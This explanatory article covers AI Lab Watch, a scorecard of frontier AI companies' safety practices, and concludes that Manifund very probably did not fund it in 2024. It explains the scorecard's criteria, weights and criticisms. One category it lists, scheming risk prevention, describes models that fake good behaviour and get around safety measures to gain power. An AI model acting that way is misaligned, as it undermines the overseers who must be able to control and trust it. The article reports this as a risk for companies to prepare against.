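# Manifund and the Funding of AI Lab Watch, 2024

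## What was AI Lab Watch, and how does Manifund give out money?

AI Lab Watch was a website that scored the leading AI companies on safety. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI strategy researcher, launched it in April 2024 and maintained it alone until September 2025. Manifund is an American charitable funding platform that has paid for many small AI safety projects. There is no public evidence that it paid for AI Lab Watch, and Stein-Perlman called the site "unfunded" at its launch.

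AI Lab Watch covered frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2023 most of these companies' safety measures were voluntary. An outsider who wanted to compare the companies had to search each one's documents and decide what good practice would look like.

### An earlier comparison

Stein-Perlman's work in AI strategy, the study of how companies and governments should act as AI grows more capable, had already included one such comparison. On 27 October 2023, just before it hosted the AI Safety Summit, the UK government published a list of 42 recommended practices for frontier AI companies, in nine categories. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, including Stein-Perlman, then checked the policies against the list in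 what they called a rapid review.

Fifteen people scored the policies, including AI safety researchers, forecasters and specialists in regulation. A policy earned two points for each practice it clearly met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked every score.

| Company | Score | Main place it lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls and audits of training data |
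| Google DeepMind | 75% | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights, prevention of misuse |

"Responsible capability scaling" means a policy, set in advance, for what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic was the only one of the six companies that had published one, which probably explains a good part of its lead. It lost points on data because it wrote little about its training data. It seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data.

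Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues summed up the result by saying that no company met more than 82% of the practices, which is a little generous to Anthropic. Because a "maybe" earned half marks, a company could reach 82% while clearly meeting only 27 of the 42 practices, or 64%. The scores also measured what the companies had written down, which is easier to check than what they do. Some practices were too vague to distinguish between the companies. All six passed "Conduct research to advance AI safety", for example, and the reviewers suggested that the government tighten the wording.

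### The launch of AI Lab Watch

*Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced the website on 30 April 2024. Stein-Perlman had collected actions that frontier AI companies could take to improve safety, then evaluated some of the companies against them. The result was a scorecard, a table of percentage scores for each company in each safety category. He chose the criteria himself and meant to keep the results current, whereas the 2023 review used the government's criteria and covered a single day's documents. Michael Keenan did most of the web development and friends gave advice, but no organisation backed the site.

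In the comments under the AI Lab Watch announcement, one person wrote that people had talked about such a site for a while, but nobody had been willing to go through the pain of making it. Another pointed out that SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, had planned to launch its own rankings that April but had nothing public yet.

The site's goal in filling the gap was less settled. One commenter assumed it was meant to put pressure on the companies, which would take a fair amount of public attention. Stein-Perlman answered that attention had been part of the original goal, but that he had realised some weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it. He said he had launched "without a sharp object-level goal", largely to learn from feedback what to aim for and whether to keep spending most of his time on the site or mostly drop it.

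He thought a more eye-catching version would need to be simpler, with criteria that most people could agree with more easily and that focused less on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). A credible organisation would run or endorse it, and recognised experts would do the scoring by a set process. The 2023 review came closer to that description than AI Lab Watch did. Stein-Perlman expected someone else to build such a version soon and thought it better to wait. Some commenters disagreed. One wondered whether this expectation was based on inside information or wishful thinking, and another argued that finding an institutional home for the existing site was more promising.

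The site as built suited people who already followed AI safety and wanted to look something up. Besides the scorecard, it had a blog, a list of other people's scorecards and a section of reference pages. Stein-Perlman thought the best reference page was a list of promises AI companies had made, which he introduced in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*. The list had no connection to the scores. He argued that promises were worth tracking because a company that has identified a good action should announce it as well as take it. Announcing it, he thought, draws attention to the action and makes the company more likely to follow through.

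An exchange under the launch post illustrates what this tracking involves. A commenter complained that the scorecard gave OpenAI no credit for its "huge" commitment of a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Stein-Perlman replied that OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, and that this might be quite little by 2027 because the industry's use of computing power was growing exponentially. The commenter answered that OpenAI staff outside the team had been complaining that the team had too much computing power, which no public document would show.

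### How money moves through Manifund

Manifund started in early 2023 as an offshoot of Manifold, a company that runs prediction markets, where people bet on future events. According to Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, an early-2024 request for money to pay its staff, it put about $3.3 million into 128 projects in its first year with the equivalent of only one and a half full-time employees.

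A grant usually takes four steps:

1. The applicant posts a project page, a public description of the work with a minimum (the least that would let it go ahead) and a funding goal.
2. A private donor or a regrantor offers money. A regrantor is a person who holds a budget that somebody else has donated, and who writes up a reason for each grant.
3. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal, legitimate and in line with the organisation's charitable mission. Under Manifund's rules they may veto any grant, though they defer strongly to the regrantor's judgement.
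4. Manifund pays the money into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it.

Applicants don't have to start by posting a page. When it launched the programme in 2023, Manifund expected most grants from regrantors to begin with a private conversation and to take less than two weeks from there. It compared the other route, in which a stranger posts a page and waits for offers, to Kickstarter. By early 2024, AI Safety Camp had raised $56,000 through that route, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had raised $190,000. Individuals can apply as well as registered charities, so a person with a website and no legal entity would qualify.

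### Where regranting came from

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to chosen individuals, who decide which projects to fund. Manifund took the idea from the Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The Future Fund's regranting program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced the scheme in February 2022, with a first group of 21 regrantors and budgets that would typically range from $250,000 to a few million dollars. The Future Fund reasoned that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities and that people spread across a field might. It would screen regrantors' choices mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and it preferred new projects to organisations that already had funders.

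Four months later, the Future Fund (2022) had signed up more than 100 regrantors and set aside over $100 million for them. The regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, and staff usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours. The staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the grants, and each dollar took less than half as much staff time as in the fund's open call for applications. Regranting was the model the staff were most excited about.

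These are a funder's opinions of its own programme, a few months in, before most of the projects had produced anything. A less flattering figure is that more than half of the regrantors had not made a single grant. The experiment was never properly evaluated because FTX collapsed later that year. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes how some recipients were left without funding and others feared having to repay their grants.

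One of the Future Fund's regrants had been a $1 million investment in Manifold. In July 2023, Manifold's offshoot, Manifund, revived the regranting model with about $2 million, including $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. Manifund gave 14 regrantors budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Unlike the Future Fund, it did not pay them for their time. It let anyone add to a regrantor's budget.

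A commenter on the launch post objected that one $50,000 budget had gone to the partner of Manifund's founder, Austin Chen. Chen replied that he and his partner, by then married and both working on the site, held budgets to test their own product, and he invited people to judge the grants on their merits. Regranting does make the donor rely on one person's judgement rather than a committee's, whoever the regrantor is. Chen also admitted that the regrantors were spending more slowly than he had expected, as had happened at the Future Fund.

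### The 2024 programme

For 2024 Manifund narrowed the programme to AI safety and cut the number of regrantors. Manifund (2024) announced in its review of the first quarter that it was allocating about $1.6 million to six people:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the Future Fund's announcement
- Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR.AI
- Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety
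- Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic
- Ryan Kidd of MATS
- Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind

Manifund gave no individual budgets in that review. An even split would come to about $267,000 each.

Most grants were much smaller than that. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million up to mid-2026, an average of around $15,000 each. There were exceptions. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Hendrycks gave $190,000 in January 2024 towards a set of questions that tests AI models' knowledge of how to make weapons of mass destruction.

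Manifund had other business besides regranting that year, and regranting was not obviously its largest. It used the same website to handle $1.35 million in grants to 33 projects chosen by the blogger Scott Alexander and a team of judges. It also ran markets in "impact certificates", which let investors back a charitable project in the hope that a later funder will reward it for succeeding, but Manifund struggled to interest investors in them.

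### Would AI Lab Watch have suited a funder like this?

AI Lab Watch looks like the kind of project that regranting is meant for, whether or not anyone at Manifund ever considered it. In 2025, Manifund described a good regrant as small, fast and local, meaning that the regrantor knows of the project through their own network and the big foundations don't know of it. It suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and said it could get money into a bank account within a week of a recommendation. Stein-Perlman was one person with no fundraising staff, working on a subject that all six regrantors knew well. Any of them could have judged the site's quality in an afternoon.

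A similar project did get money this way in 2024. Gavin Leech wanted to update a survey of who was working on what in AI safety. Like AI Lab Watch, the survey was a reference work compiled by hand from scattered sources. According to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Leech asked for $8,000 for a basic version or $17,000 for a fuller one. Nanda and Kidd quickly gave $9,000 between them. The foundation Open Philanthropy then added $5,000 after one of its staff found the proposal through a Manifund post, and other donors gave $12,000. The survey came out that December and received about half as many upvotes as the previous edition. Richardson, who works for Manifund, still thought it was a good grant, though Nanda was less sure.

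But a scorecard, unlike a survey, has to be kept up to date after it is published. Chen once estimated that $10,000 covers one or two months of a person's salary after tax. At that rate, a typical regrant would have paid for between a few weeks and ten months of Stein-Perlman's work. Manifund thought larger, slower funders were better placed to support an organisation's yearly plans.

Two of the six regrantors also worked for companies that the site scored, which was awkward. If an Anthropic employee had funded a scorecard on which Anthropic did comparatively well, critics could easily have attacked the grant, though Manifund's practice of publishing its grants would at least have made the connection public. The other four had no such tie to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but they were few and busy, and many regrantors in the earlier schemes had been slow to spend anything. The regrantors'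 preferences may have mattered too. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* acknowledges that past grants had favoured technical research and that the organisation wanted to do more in policy and advocacy.

Money may not have been what Stein-Perlman most wanted. In his launch post's list of ways to help, he asked for corrections, better criteria, collaborators, web developers, an institutional home and a job offer, but not donations.

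## Did Manifund fund AI Lab Watch in 2024?

Manifund very probably did not fund AI Lab Watch in 2024. There is no known Manifund project page or regrant for it, and Stein-Perlman's account on the platform shows no payments to him for the project.

When he launched the site on 30 April 2024, he described it as "unincorporated, unfunded" and unaffiliated with any organisation. That is good evidence against a grant before the launch, but it can't speak for the other eight months of the year. For those, the best evidence is his Manifund profile. As it stood in November 2026, the profile on Manifund showed one deposit of $700 and seven gifts to six projects:

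| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong | $250 |
| MATS (two gifts) | $210 |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity | $200 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker | $20 |
| LEAH Coworking Space | $10 |
| A series of 52 videos and podcasts on AI alignment | $10 |
| **Total** | **$700** |

No money came in apart from the deposit. An older copy of the same profile, Manifund's *Zach Stein-Perlman*, shows a zero balance and no project of his own, so he seems never to have asked for money there.

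He knew how the platform worked. In 2023 he had commented on a funding request for a research post, asking how far $61,000 would go. Some months later he praised a policy research group on its project page and wrote that he would be very excited to fund it if he were a regrantor.

### Where did the $700 come from?

The $700 was probably not Stein-Perlman's own money. In August 2024 Manifund launched EA Community Choice, a $200,000 round in which members of the effective altruism (EA) community decided which projects to support. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. An anonymous donor supplied the $200,000. Manifund set aside half of it to hand out in small sums from 20 August, first come, first served. Everyone could claim $100, plus another $100 for each of these:

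- pledging to give away 10% of their income
- organising an EA group
- having 100 or more karma (points from other users' votes) on the EA Forum
- volunteering at certain conferences
- working full-time at an EA organisation or on an EA grant
- having done any of the above before 2022
- having had a Manifund account before August 2024

The maximum was $800, so $700 would be the basic sum plus six of the seven bonuses. Stein-Perlman clearly qualified for at least two bonuses. His Manifund comments go back to 2023, and his May 2024 EA Forum post about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust alone had a score of 134.

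The Manifund profile of Neel Nanda, one of the 2024 regrantors, shows much the same pattern, with a deposit of $600 followed by nine gifts of $50 or $100. Four went to projects that Stein-Perlman also supported. Nanda already had a regranting budget of $250,000, and it is hard to see why he would add $600 to it except through this round. The origin of the $700 is still an inference, because the profile labels that deposit only "Manifund Bank".

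Manifund used the other $100,000 to match people's gifts through quadratic funding, a method that favours projects with many donors. The standard formula adds up the square roots of a project's gifts, squares the result and subtracts their total. Ten gifts of $10 earn a match of $900 before scaling to fit the $100,000, while one gift of $100 earns nothing. This may be why Stein-Perlman gave two of his projects just $10 each.

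If the $700 did come from the round, it was not income, because participants could only give the money to projects that had signed up. AI Lab Watch could perhaps have been one of those projects, since Manifund was looking for information resources and software as well as groups and events. Manifund suggested giving according to how much value people had already got from a project, which amounts to retroactive funding. It even let participants give to their own projects if they said so in a comment. But the round was for projects that helped people learn about EA, meet others in the community or increase their impact, and a scorecard of AI companies only loosely fits that description. There is no sign that Stein-Perlman entered AI Lab Watch in the round.

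### How much does a missing record prove?

The lack of a public record is stronger evidence that no grant was made when the funder is Manifund than it would be for most funders. For each regrant, Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the grant's size, a project description and the regrantor's reasons. It recommends seeking grants that are unsuited to publication elsewhere, for example from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund.

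Manifund has made exceptions, such as in 2025, when it approved a grant to a doctoral student in the UK whose project page gives only the initial "H". The page lists the first year's tuition, living costs and visa fees as $87,543. Austin Chen wrote that Manifund generally prefers not to keep identities private, but that he had checked the details with the person recommending the grant and thought a pseudonym was reasonable in this case. He wondered about charging a 20% fee for such grants in future, instead of the usual 5%, to cover the extra work.

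H's page still describes the research and names several places where H had worked. A pseudonymous page for AI Lab Watch would have had to describe a website that scored AI companies on safety, so most of Manifund's users would have guessed whose it was.

Nanda's regrantor profile lists ten regrants, worth about $117,000, made after he received his first $250,000 and before he received a second $250,000. None went to AI Lab Watch. About 85% of the money went to technical research, mostly on how AI models work internally. Manifund's *Adam Gleave* lists no grant to the site either. Gleave had returned $364,470 of an earlier $400,000 budget after making two grants. He then received $225,000 and still had $122,898 of it in late 2024. So a lack of money does not explain why neither of these regrantors funded AI Lab Watch.

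That leaves four other regrantors from the 2024 programme. A grant from any of them should appear on Stein-Perlman's own profile, so the profile is stronger evidence than any one donor's record. A third-party list of 377 Manifund grants has no entry for AI Lab Watch, though the list could easily have gaps. A late reward for the 2024 work also looks unlikely, because Manifund's index of 146 regrants from April 2025 to June 2026 does not include one.

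### Could the money have come through Lightcone?

A grant can also reach a project through another organisation. Lightcone is the obvious one to check because it designed the 2025 version of AI Lab Watch and had raised $238,000 on Manifund by mid-2026, including $135,000 from four regrantors since April 2025.

These donors were funding Lightcone as a whole. Manifund's fundraising page, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, lists a yearly budget of about $2.7 million, with $1.4 million for LessWrong and related online infrastructure, $0.9 million for Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and $0.4 million for overheads. The budget has no line for AI Lab Watch. If Lightcone's staff spent paid hours on Stein-Perlman's site, that was Lightcone's choice and did not turn donations to Lightcone into grants to AI Lab Watch.

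The dates don't fit well either. Of the four regrantors, only Thomas Larsen, who gave $10,000, donated before Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The other $125,000 came in December 2025 and January 2026. One of the later donors, Alexandra Bates, cited Lightcone's "websites for good causes" as a reason for giving $50,000, but AI Lab Watch was no longer active by then. The only known Manifund money between the two in 2024 was a $250 gift from Stein-Perlman to Lightcone.

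### Did anyone else pay for it?

One funding record names AI Lab Watch. It comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs rounds in which a group of recommenders advises wealthy donors on grants. A copy of the fund's 2025 list on Longterm Wiki shows $371,000 from its main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, for "General support of AI Lab Watch", with Lightcone as the receiving charity.

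Lightcone would have acted as a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that accepts money for a project with no legal entity of its own. According to its fundraising page, Lightcone has done this for a number of young projects. The entry is a recommendation, however, and does not confirm that Tallinn paid the money or that any of it reached Stein-Perlman.

The sum is about 24 times the average Manifund regrant, and more than each of the six regrantors would have had in 2024 if Manifund had split the budget evenly. By Chen's estimate of salary costs, it would pay one person for three to six years. A year after AI Lab Watch started as one person's unfunded project, someone advising Tallinn evidently thought it was worth supporting on the scale of a small organisation.

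No outside funder of AI Lab Watch is known for 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious place for a lone researcher to apply. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund accepted about 19% of applications over those 11 months and that its average grant was roughly $38,000. It very likely did not fund AI Lab Watch in that period, because Stein-Perlman called the site unfunded a month later. The main contribution was probably his own labour.

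### Two similar projects that did get grants

Manifund's regrantors did support similar work when asked, such as Leech's survey of AI safety research. On the project page for *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech explained that the 2023 edition had been unpaid because the team had tried and failed to get retroactive funding. This time he set prices in advance. The basic version, at $8,000, meant 80 hours of work. A $13,000 version would have much more checking and commentary, and the fullest version would add a section on academic research and a formal report for policymakers.

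Nanda paid the $8,000. He thought such collections were useful to newcomers mainly as a list of research areas and key links, and Leech had convinced him that the previous edition still had enough readers to be worth updating. But he doubted that much had changed since 2023. He expected the cheap version to contain more errors, but he thought readers would point out most of them in the comments and that a more expensive version would have errors too.

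When Matt Putz announced Open Philanthropy's contribution, he said the survey would have been eligible for the foundation's own open call, and worried that applicants did not realise how broad the call was. The call covered resources, media and communications, among other things, so AI Lab Watch might have qualified too. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* lists the grant under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks.

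Manifund has since used the survey to advertise regranting. Its *Why self fund your regranting* says that Nanda's $8,000 led Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to "fund the rest". This gives the foundation too much credit, since other donors gave more than its $5,000. Still, the public page and a forum post by Chen clearly helped Leech find money. He raised more than he needed and put the surplus towards the 2025 edition. In his final report on Manifund, he wrote that only one entry had needed notable edits after publication, which he took as weak evidence that the survey had few errors.

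SaferAI, which rates companies, was closer to AI Lab Watch in subject. Gleave gave it about $100,000 in 2025. On its Manifund page, SaferAI said it would use its next $300,000 to hire machine learning researchers and research assistants, make more use of its part-time senior staff, and start paying its executive director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants.

Gleave's reasons were mostly about the organisation. He wrote that SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management and standards since starting in 2023, and that its team had varied experience and good contacts among policymakers. He worried that its leaders were inexperienced and were taking on too much at once, including standards, ratings and policy advice. He would have been happy to fund the full $300,000, but he had only about $125,000 left and wanted to keep some of it for small projects. He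 had not searched widely for alternatives, so he claimed only that SaferAI was good enough to fund, not that it was the best use of the money.

The SaferAI grant suggests that a regrantor from the 2024 group had no objection in principle to funding people who rate AI companies, although ratings were only one part of SaferAI's work. The $125,000 also closely matches the balance on Gleave's profile in late 2024, so he probably had the money while Stein-Perlman was working on AI Lab Watch without a known funder.

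The biggest difference may be that Leech and SaferAI asked for money. Both wrote a page explaining to donors what they would do with more funding. Stein-Perlman had no such page, and he had already built AI Lab Watch by the time most people heard of it. Paying him for that work would have meant retroactive funding, which Leech had failed to get for his first survey and which Gleave was reluctant to provide. In 2024, Gleave gave $38,952 to someone whose new organisation had not worked out, but explained that he would not normally pay for such work after the fact. He made an exception because the applicant had good reason to expect other funding, which then fell through. Stein-Perlman would have had a better chance if he had asked for money to maintain AI Lab Watch for the next year.

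## How did AI Lab Watch score the companies?

Stein-Perlman scored the companies with a weighted checklist of actions. He looked for public evidence that each company was taking each action, and scored the company accordingly. He grouped the actions into categories and weighted both the actions and the categories, so that the scores combined into one percentage per company. The first version of the scorecard dates from April 2024, and a second replaced it in May 2025.

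### The 2024 scorecard

The first version covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Its categories included risk assessment, training, deployment, security, internal governance and alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest at launch. Anthropic's total was 45%, which Stein-Perlman soon raised to 48%. Microsoft scored 1% for risk assessment.

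One criterion was whether a company let outsiders test its models for dangerous capabilities. A commenter suggested giving Google DeepMind credit for this, because it had reportedly let the UK's AI safety institute use a model before release. Stein-Perlman replied that the institute seemed to have had access only to a system with its safety training and filters in place, so Google DeepMind shouldn't get too much credit. Testers with that kind of access may miss what the model could do for someone who got around those safeguards.

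AI Lab Watch's deployment category favoured companies that kept their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. A company that released its weights could still pass if it had named a test result that would make it stop releasing them. An adviser to Stein-Perlman on the project thought this was too strict, since a company might assess the risks well and reasonably decide to release a model. The adviser also thought companies should get credit for a credible plan to add safeguards once models were powerful enough to need them. Stein-Perlman agreed about the plans but didn't think the change would affect any company's score yet.

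### The 2025 scorecard

AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* announced that Stein-Perlman had redone the scorecard's content from scratch. The new version added xAI and DeepSeek, and readers could click on a row, column or cell to see the evidence behind it. He also started a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about the companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was analysing those tests.

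The new scorecard had seven categories:

- **Risk assessment:** testing models for dangerous capabilities, measuring how much they help people do harm, and preparing to check how they would act in high-stakes situations
- **Scheming risk prevention:** preparing for models that might fake good behaviour and get around safety measures in order to gain power
- **Boosting safety research:** doing and publishing research on extreme risks, and giving outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models
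- **Misuse prevention:** preparing to stop users from causing a catastrophe with a model, once models are capable of it
- **Extreme security:** preparing to protect model weights and code from the world's best hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research
- **Sharing risk information:** telling others about incidents, risks and capabilities, while keeping some capabilities research private
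- **Planning:** having a plan in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be difficult

AI Lab Watch (2025) gave the following scores as of 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
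| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

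These scores are now well over a year old. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026), a different scorecard from July 2026, still ranked Anthropic first, but it ranked OpenAI second and xAI seventh, down from fourth.

Anthropic scored 48% in 2024 and 27% in 2025. Stein-Perlman had changed the criteria in between, so the lower score doesn't mean that the company had become less safe.

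### How a total was calculated

To get a company's total, multiply its score in each category by the category's weight and add up the results. For Anthropic in July 2025:

| Category | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 44 × 0.27 | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 3 × 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | 68 × 0.14 | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 × 0.12 | 1.44 |
| Extreme security | 3 × 0.12 | 0.36 |
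| Sharing risk information | 35 × 0.08 | 2.80 |
| Planning | 14 × 0.06 | 0.84 |
| **Total** | | **27.47** |

This rounds to the published 27%. The same method gives the published total for every other company except DeepSeek, whose score comes to 1.54 but appears as 1%. The category scores are rounded, which would explain the difference.

Anthropic got more than three-quarters of its points from risk assessment and safety research. If safety research mattered twice as much as Stein-Perlman thought, its weight would rise from 14 to 28, and Anthropic would have 36.99 points out of 114, or 32%. Doubling the weight on scheming instead would lower Anthropic's score to 23%.

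The order of the top three depends much less on the weights. Doubling any one category's weight leaves Anthropic first, Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third. Planning was Google DeepMind's strongest category relative to Anthropic, and its weight would have to be about ten times the original to put Google DeepMind first. Smaller changes can affect the lower ranks. Doubling the weight on sharing risk information would move xAI ahead of Meta, because xAI scored 28% in that category and almost nothing in the others.

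The totals are low mainly because Stein-Perlman put a lot of weight on things that hardly any company was doing. The scheming, misuse and extreme security categories made up 45% of the weight, and no company scored above 12% in any of them. A company that matched the best score in every category would have had a total of only 29%.

### Were the scores too precise?

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the website had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing and much better than any existing substitute. He didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing their value, and he thought a more cautious presentation would leave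 out real information.

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, who had worked on the design, defended the numbers by arguing that readers would otherwise face a huge amount of prose. He wrote that they could use the table to decide where to look, usually where the companies differed most or where a score was especially high or low. This is a good argument for having a table, but coarse grades would guide readers nearly as well as exact percentages.

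Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's position but thought it was silly to give a score based on guesswork. When others disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody had replied three months later.

A company with full marks on every action Stein-Perlman had listed would score 100%, but it would not necessarily be safe, since he said the list was incomplete and some important things were hard to measure. A score of 37% is harder to interpret, because it could come from doing a few things well or many things badly. According to AI Lab Watch, the weights and the scores on individual criteria were "largely judgment calls", and Stein-Perlman endorsed the words more than the numbers.

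He could have defined the scores more clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' written safety policies, explains what its percentages mean. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for barely acknowledging it and 25% for addressing it partly, with few details. Scores in the middle of the scale rise in steps of 25 points, so scorers don't have to choose between 36% and 37%. The weights are still a matter of judgement, as they were at AI Lab Watch.

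In the 2025 scorecard, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored much higher than the other four companies on Stein-Perlman's criteria. Differences of one or two points were too small to mean much.

### What public information left out

Dan Hendrycks, commenting as "Dan H" two days after the 2024 launch, objected that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting valuable assets. Stein-Perlman replied that he had the same impression, but that it was hard to measure a company's security with objective criteria and public information. He said the site had disclaimers about this in several places, and he asked for better criteria. Hendrycks mentioned that Google used physical security keys for logging in, which some other companies did not do reliably, but he wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like.

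The 2025 version avoided some of this problem by using a much higher standard, which required companies to show that they were preparing for attacks by the world's most capable hackers. Hardly any could, so Google DeepMind got 5%, Anthropic 3% and everyone else zero. But a company with good ordinary security therefore got almost no credit for it.

Stein-Perlman had tried to fill such gaps by asking the companies directly. *Questions for labs*, a post he published in 2024, lists his questions. He asked Meta whether any level of risk would make it stop releasing model weights, and Google DeepMind what powers its safety councils had. He asked several companies whether they let outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and whether they could promise not to use agreements that stop former staff from criticising them.

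Stein-Perlman got one reply in the first week, from someone who was not speaking for their company and answered none of the questions. He failed to reach Microsoft. He said he wasn't trying to shame the companies, since he had given them only a week and hadn't pushed hard for answers.

After the questions were published, Hatfield-Dodds sent corrections and two pieces of information about Anthropic that had not been public. Stein-Perlman updated the scorecard in response, which raised Anthropic's score by three points. No other company had sent substantive corrections by then. Correcting mistakes made the scorecard more accurate, but it also favored companies whose staff took the time to respond. A difference between two companies' scores could therefore partly reflect how open they were or how interested their employees were in AI Lab Watch, as well as how safely they worked.

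### Whose priorities?

More broadly, Hendrycks criticized the 2024 scorecard for focusing on AI systems escaping human control and giving too little attention to other extreme risks, such as biological weapons. He complained that in the training category, a company got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check) as for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He thought red teaming was easier to assess. He also thought the site gave too many points for voluntary promises and was "too quirky" to put social pressure on the companies.

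Stein-Perlman thanked him for the feedback but disagreed with some of its factual claims. He doesn't seem to have changed his priorities, since the 2025 scorecard gave scheming 21% of the weight and misuse 12%.

Hendrycks was a Manifund regrantor that year, so his criticism shows that at least one regrantor knew about AI Lab Watch within days of its launch and had serious doubts about how it worked.

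Another commenter on the 2024 scorecard wanted to be able to change the weights, so Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet that allowed it. This was probably the best reply available to people who disagreed with his priorities, because they could see how much different weights changed the scores, as in the calculation above. It was less helpful to anyone who thought he had left out something important.

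AI Lab Watch scored companies on a checklist of actions, which left out their incentives. A commenter, Linch, pointed out that the site rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad companies because of their actions, although their position in the industry might be bad for safety. Large technology companies, by contrast, have many sources of income besides AI. Google DeepMind's staff, for example, hold shares in Google's parent company, so most of the variation in their earnings would not come from AI, at least in the short term. Linch wasn't sure how much weight to give this compared with the companies' actions.

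None of the seven categories in the 2025 scorecard was about lobbying. A commenter on *Questions for labs* had argued that a company with slightly worse internal governance but a better influence on governments could be the more responsible one overall. Stein-Perlman first replied that regulation was messy, and that a company might support a law in public while privately trying to fix its flaws. He later called this reply misleading and said he believed OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, but he was nervous about judging companies on rumours.

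## What effect did the site have, and why did it stop?

AI Lab Watch impressed many people who work on AI safety, and one of its investigations reached the readers of a popular blog. The site's influence on the companies is unproven. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025 without giving a public reason, and he now researches where donors should give.

### Attention and use

The launch announcement was one of Stein-Perlman's most popular posts on the EA Forum, with a score of 128. Only one of his earlier posts had scored higher, and it shared someone else's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. A month later, his post about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust overtook the launch announcement. The post introducing his list of companies' promises scored only 9. Forum readers were much keener on criticism than on reference material, which made up most of the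 site.

Akash argued in *Akash's Shortform* that people have too little incentive to criticise AI companies. Stein-Perlman replied that feedback on AI Lab Watch from senior AI safety people had been "overwhelmingly positive", though he admitted that his sample was biased. Dan Hendrycks, for one, had been openly critical.

Commenters on the launch post argued over whether OpenAI deserved credit for promising computing power to its Superalignment team. Later in 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep the promise. The company replied that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team.

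Stein-Perlman first called this gaslighting. He then checked the original announcement and found that OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, with the team as its main bet. He concluded that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the promise but perhaps not the letter, since the wording allowed it to provide nothing until 2027. In hindsight, his caution at the launch seems more justified than the commenter's enthusiasm.

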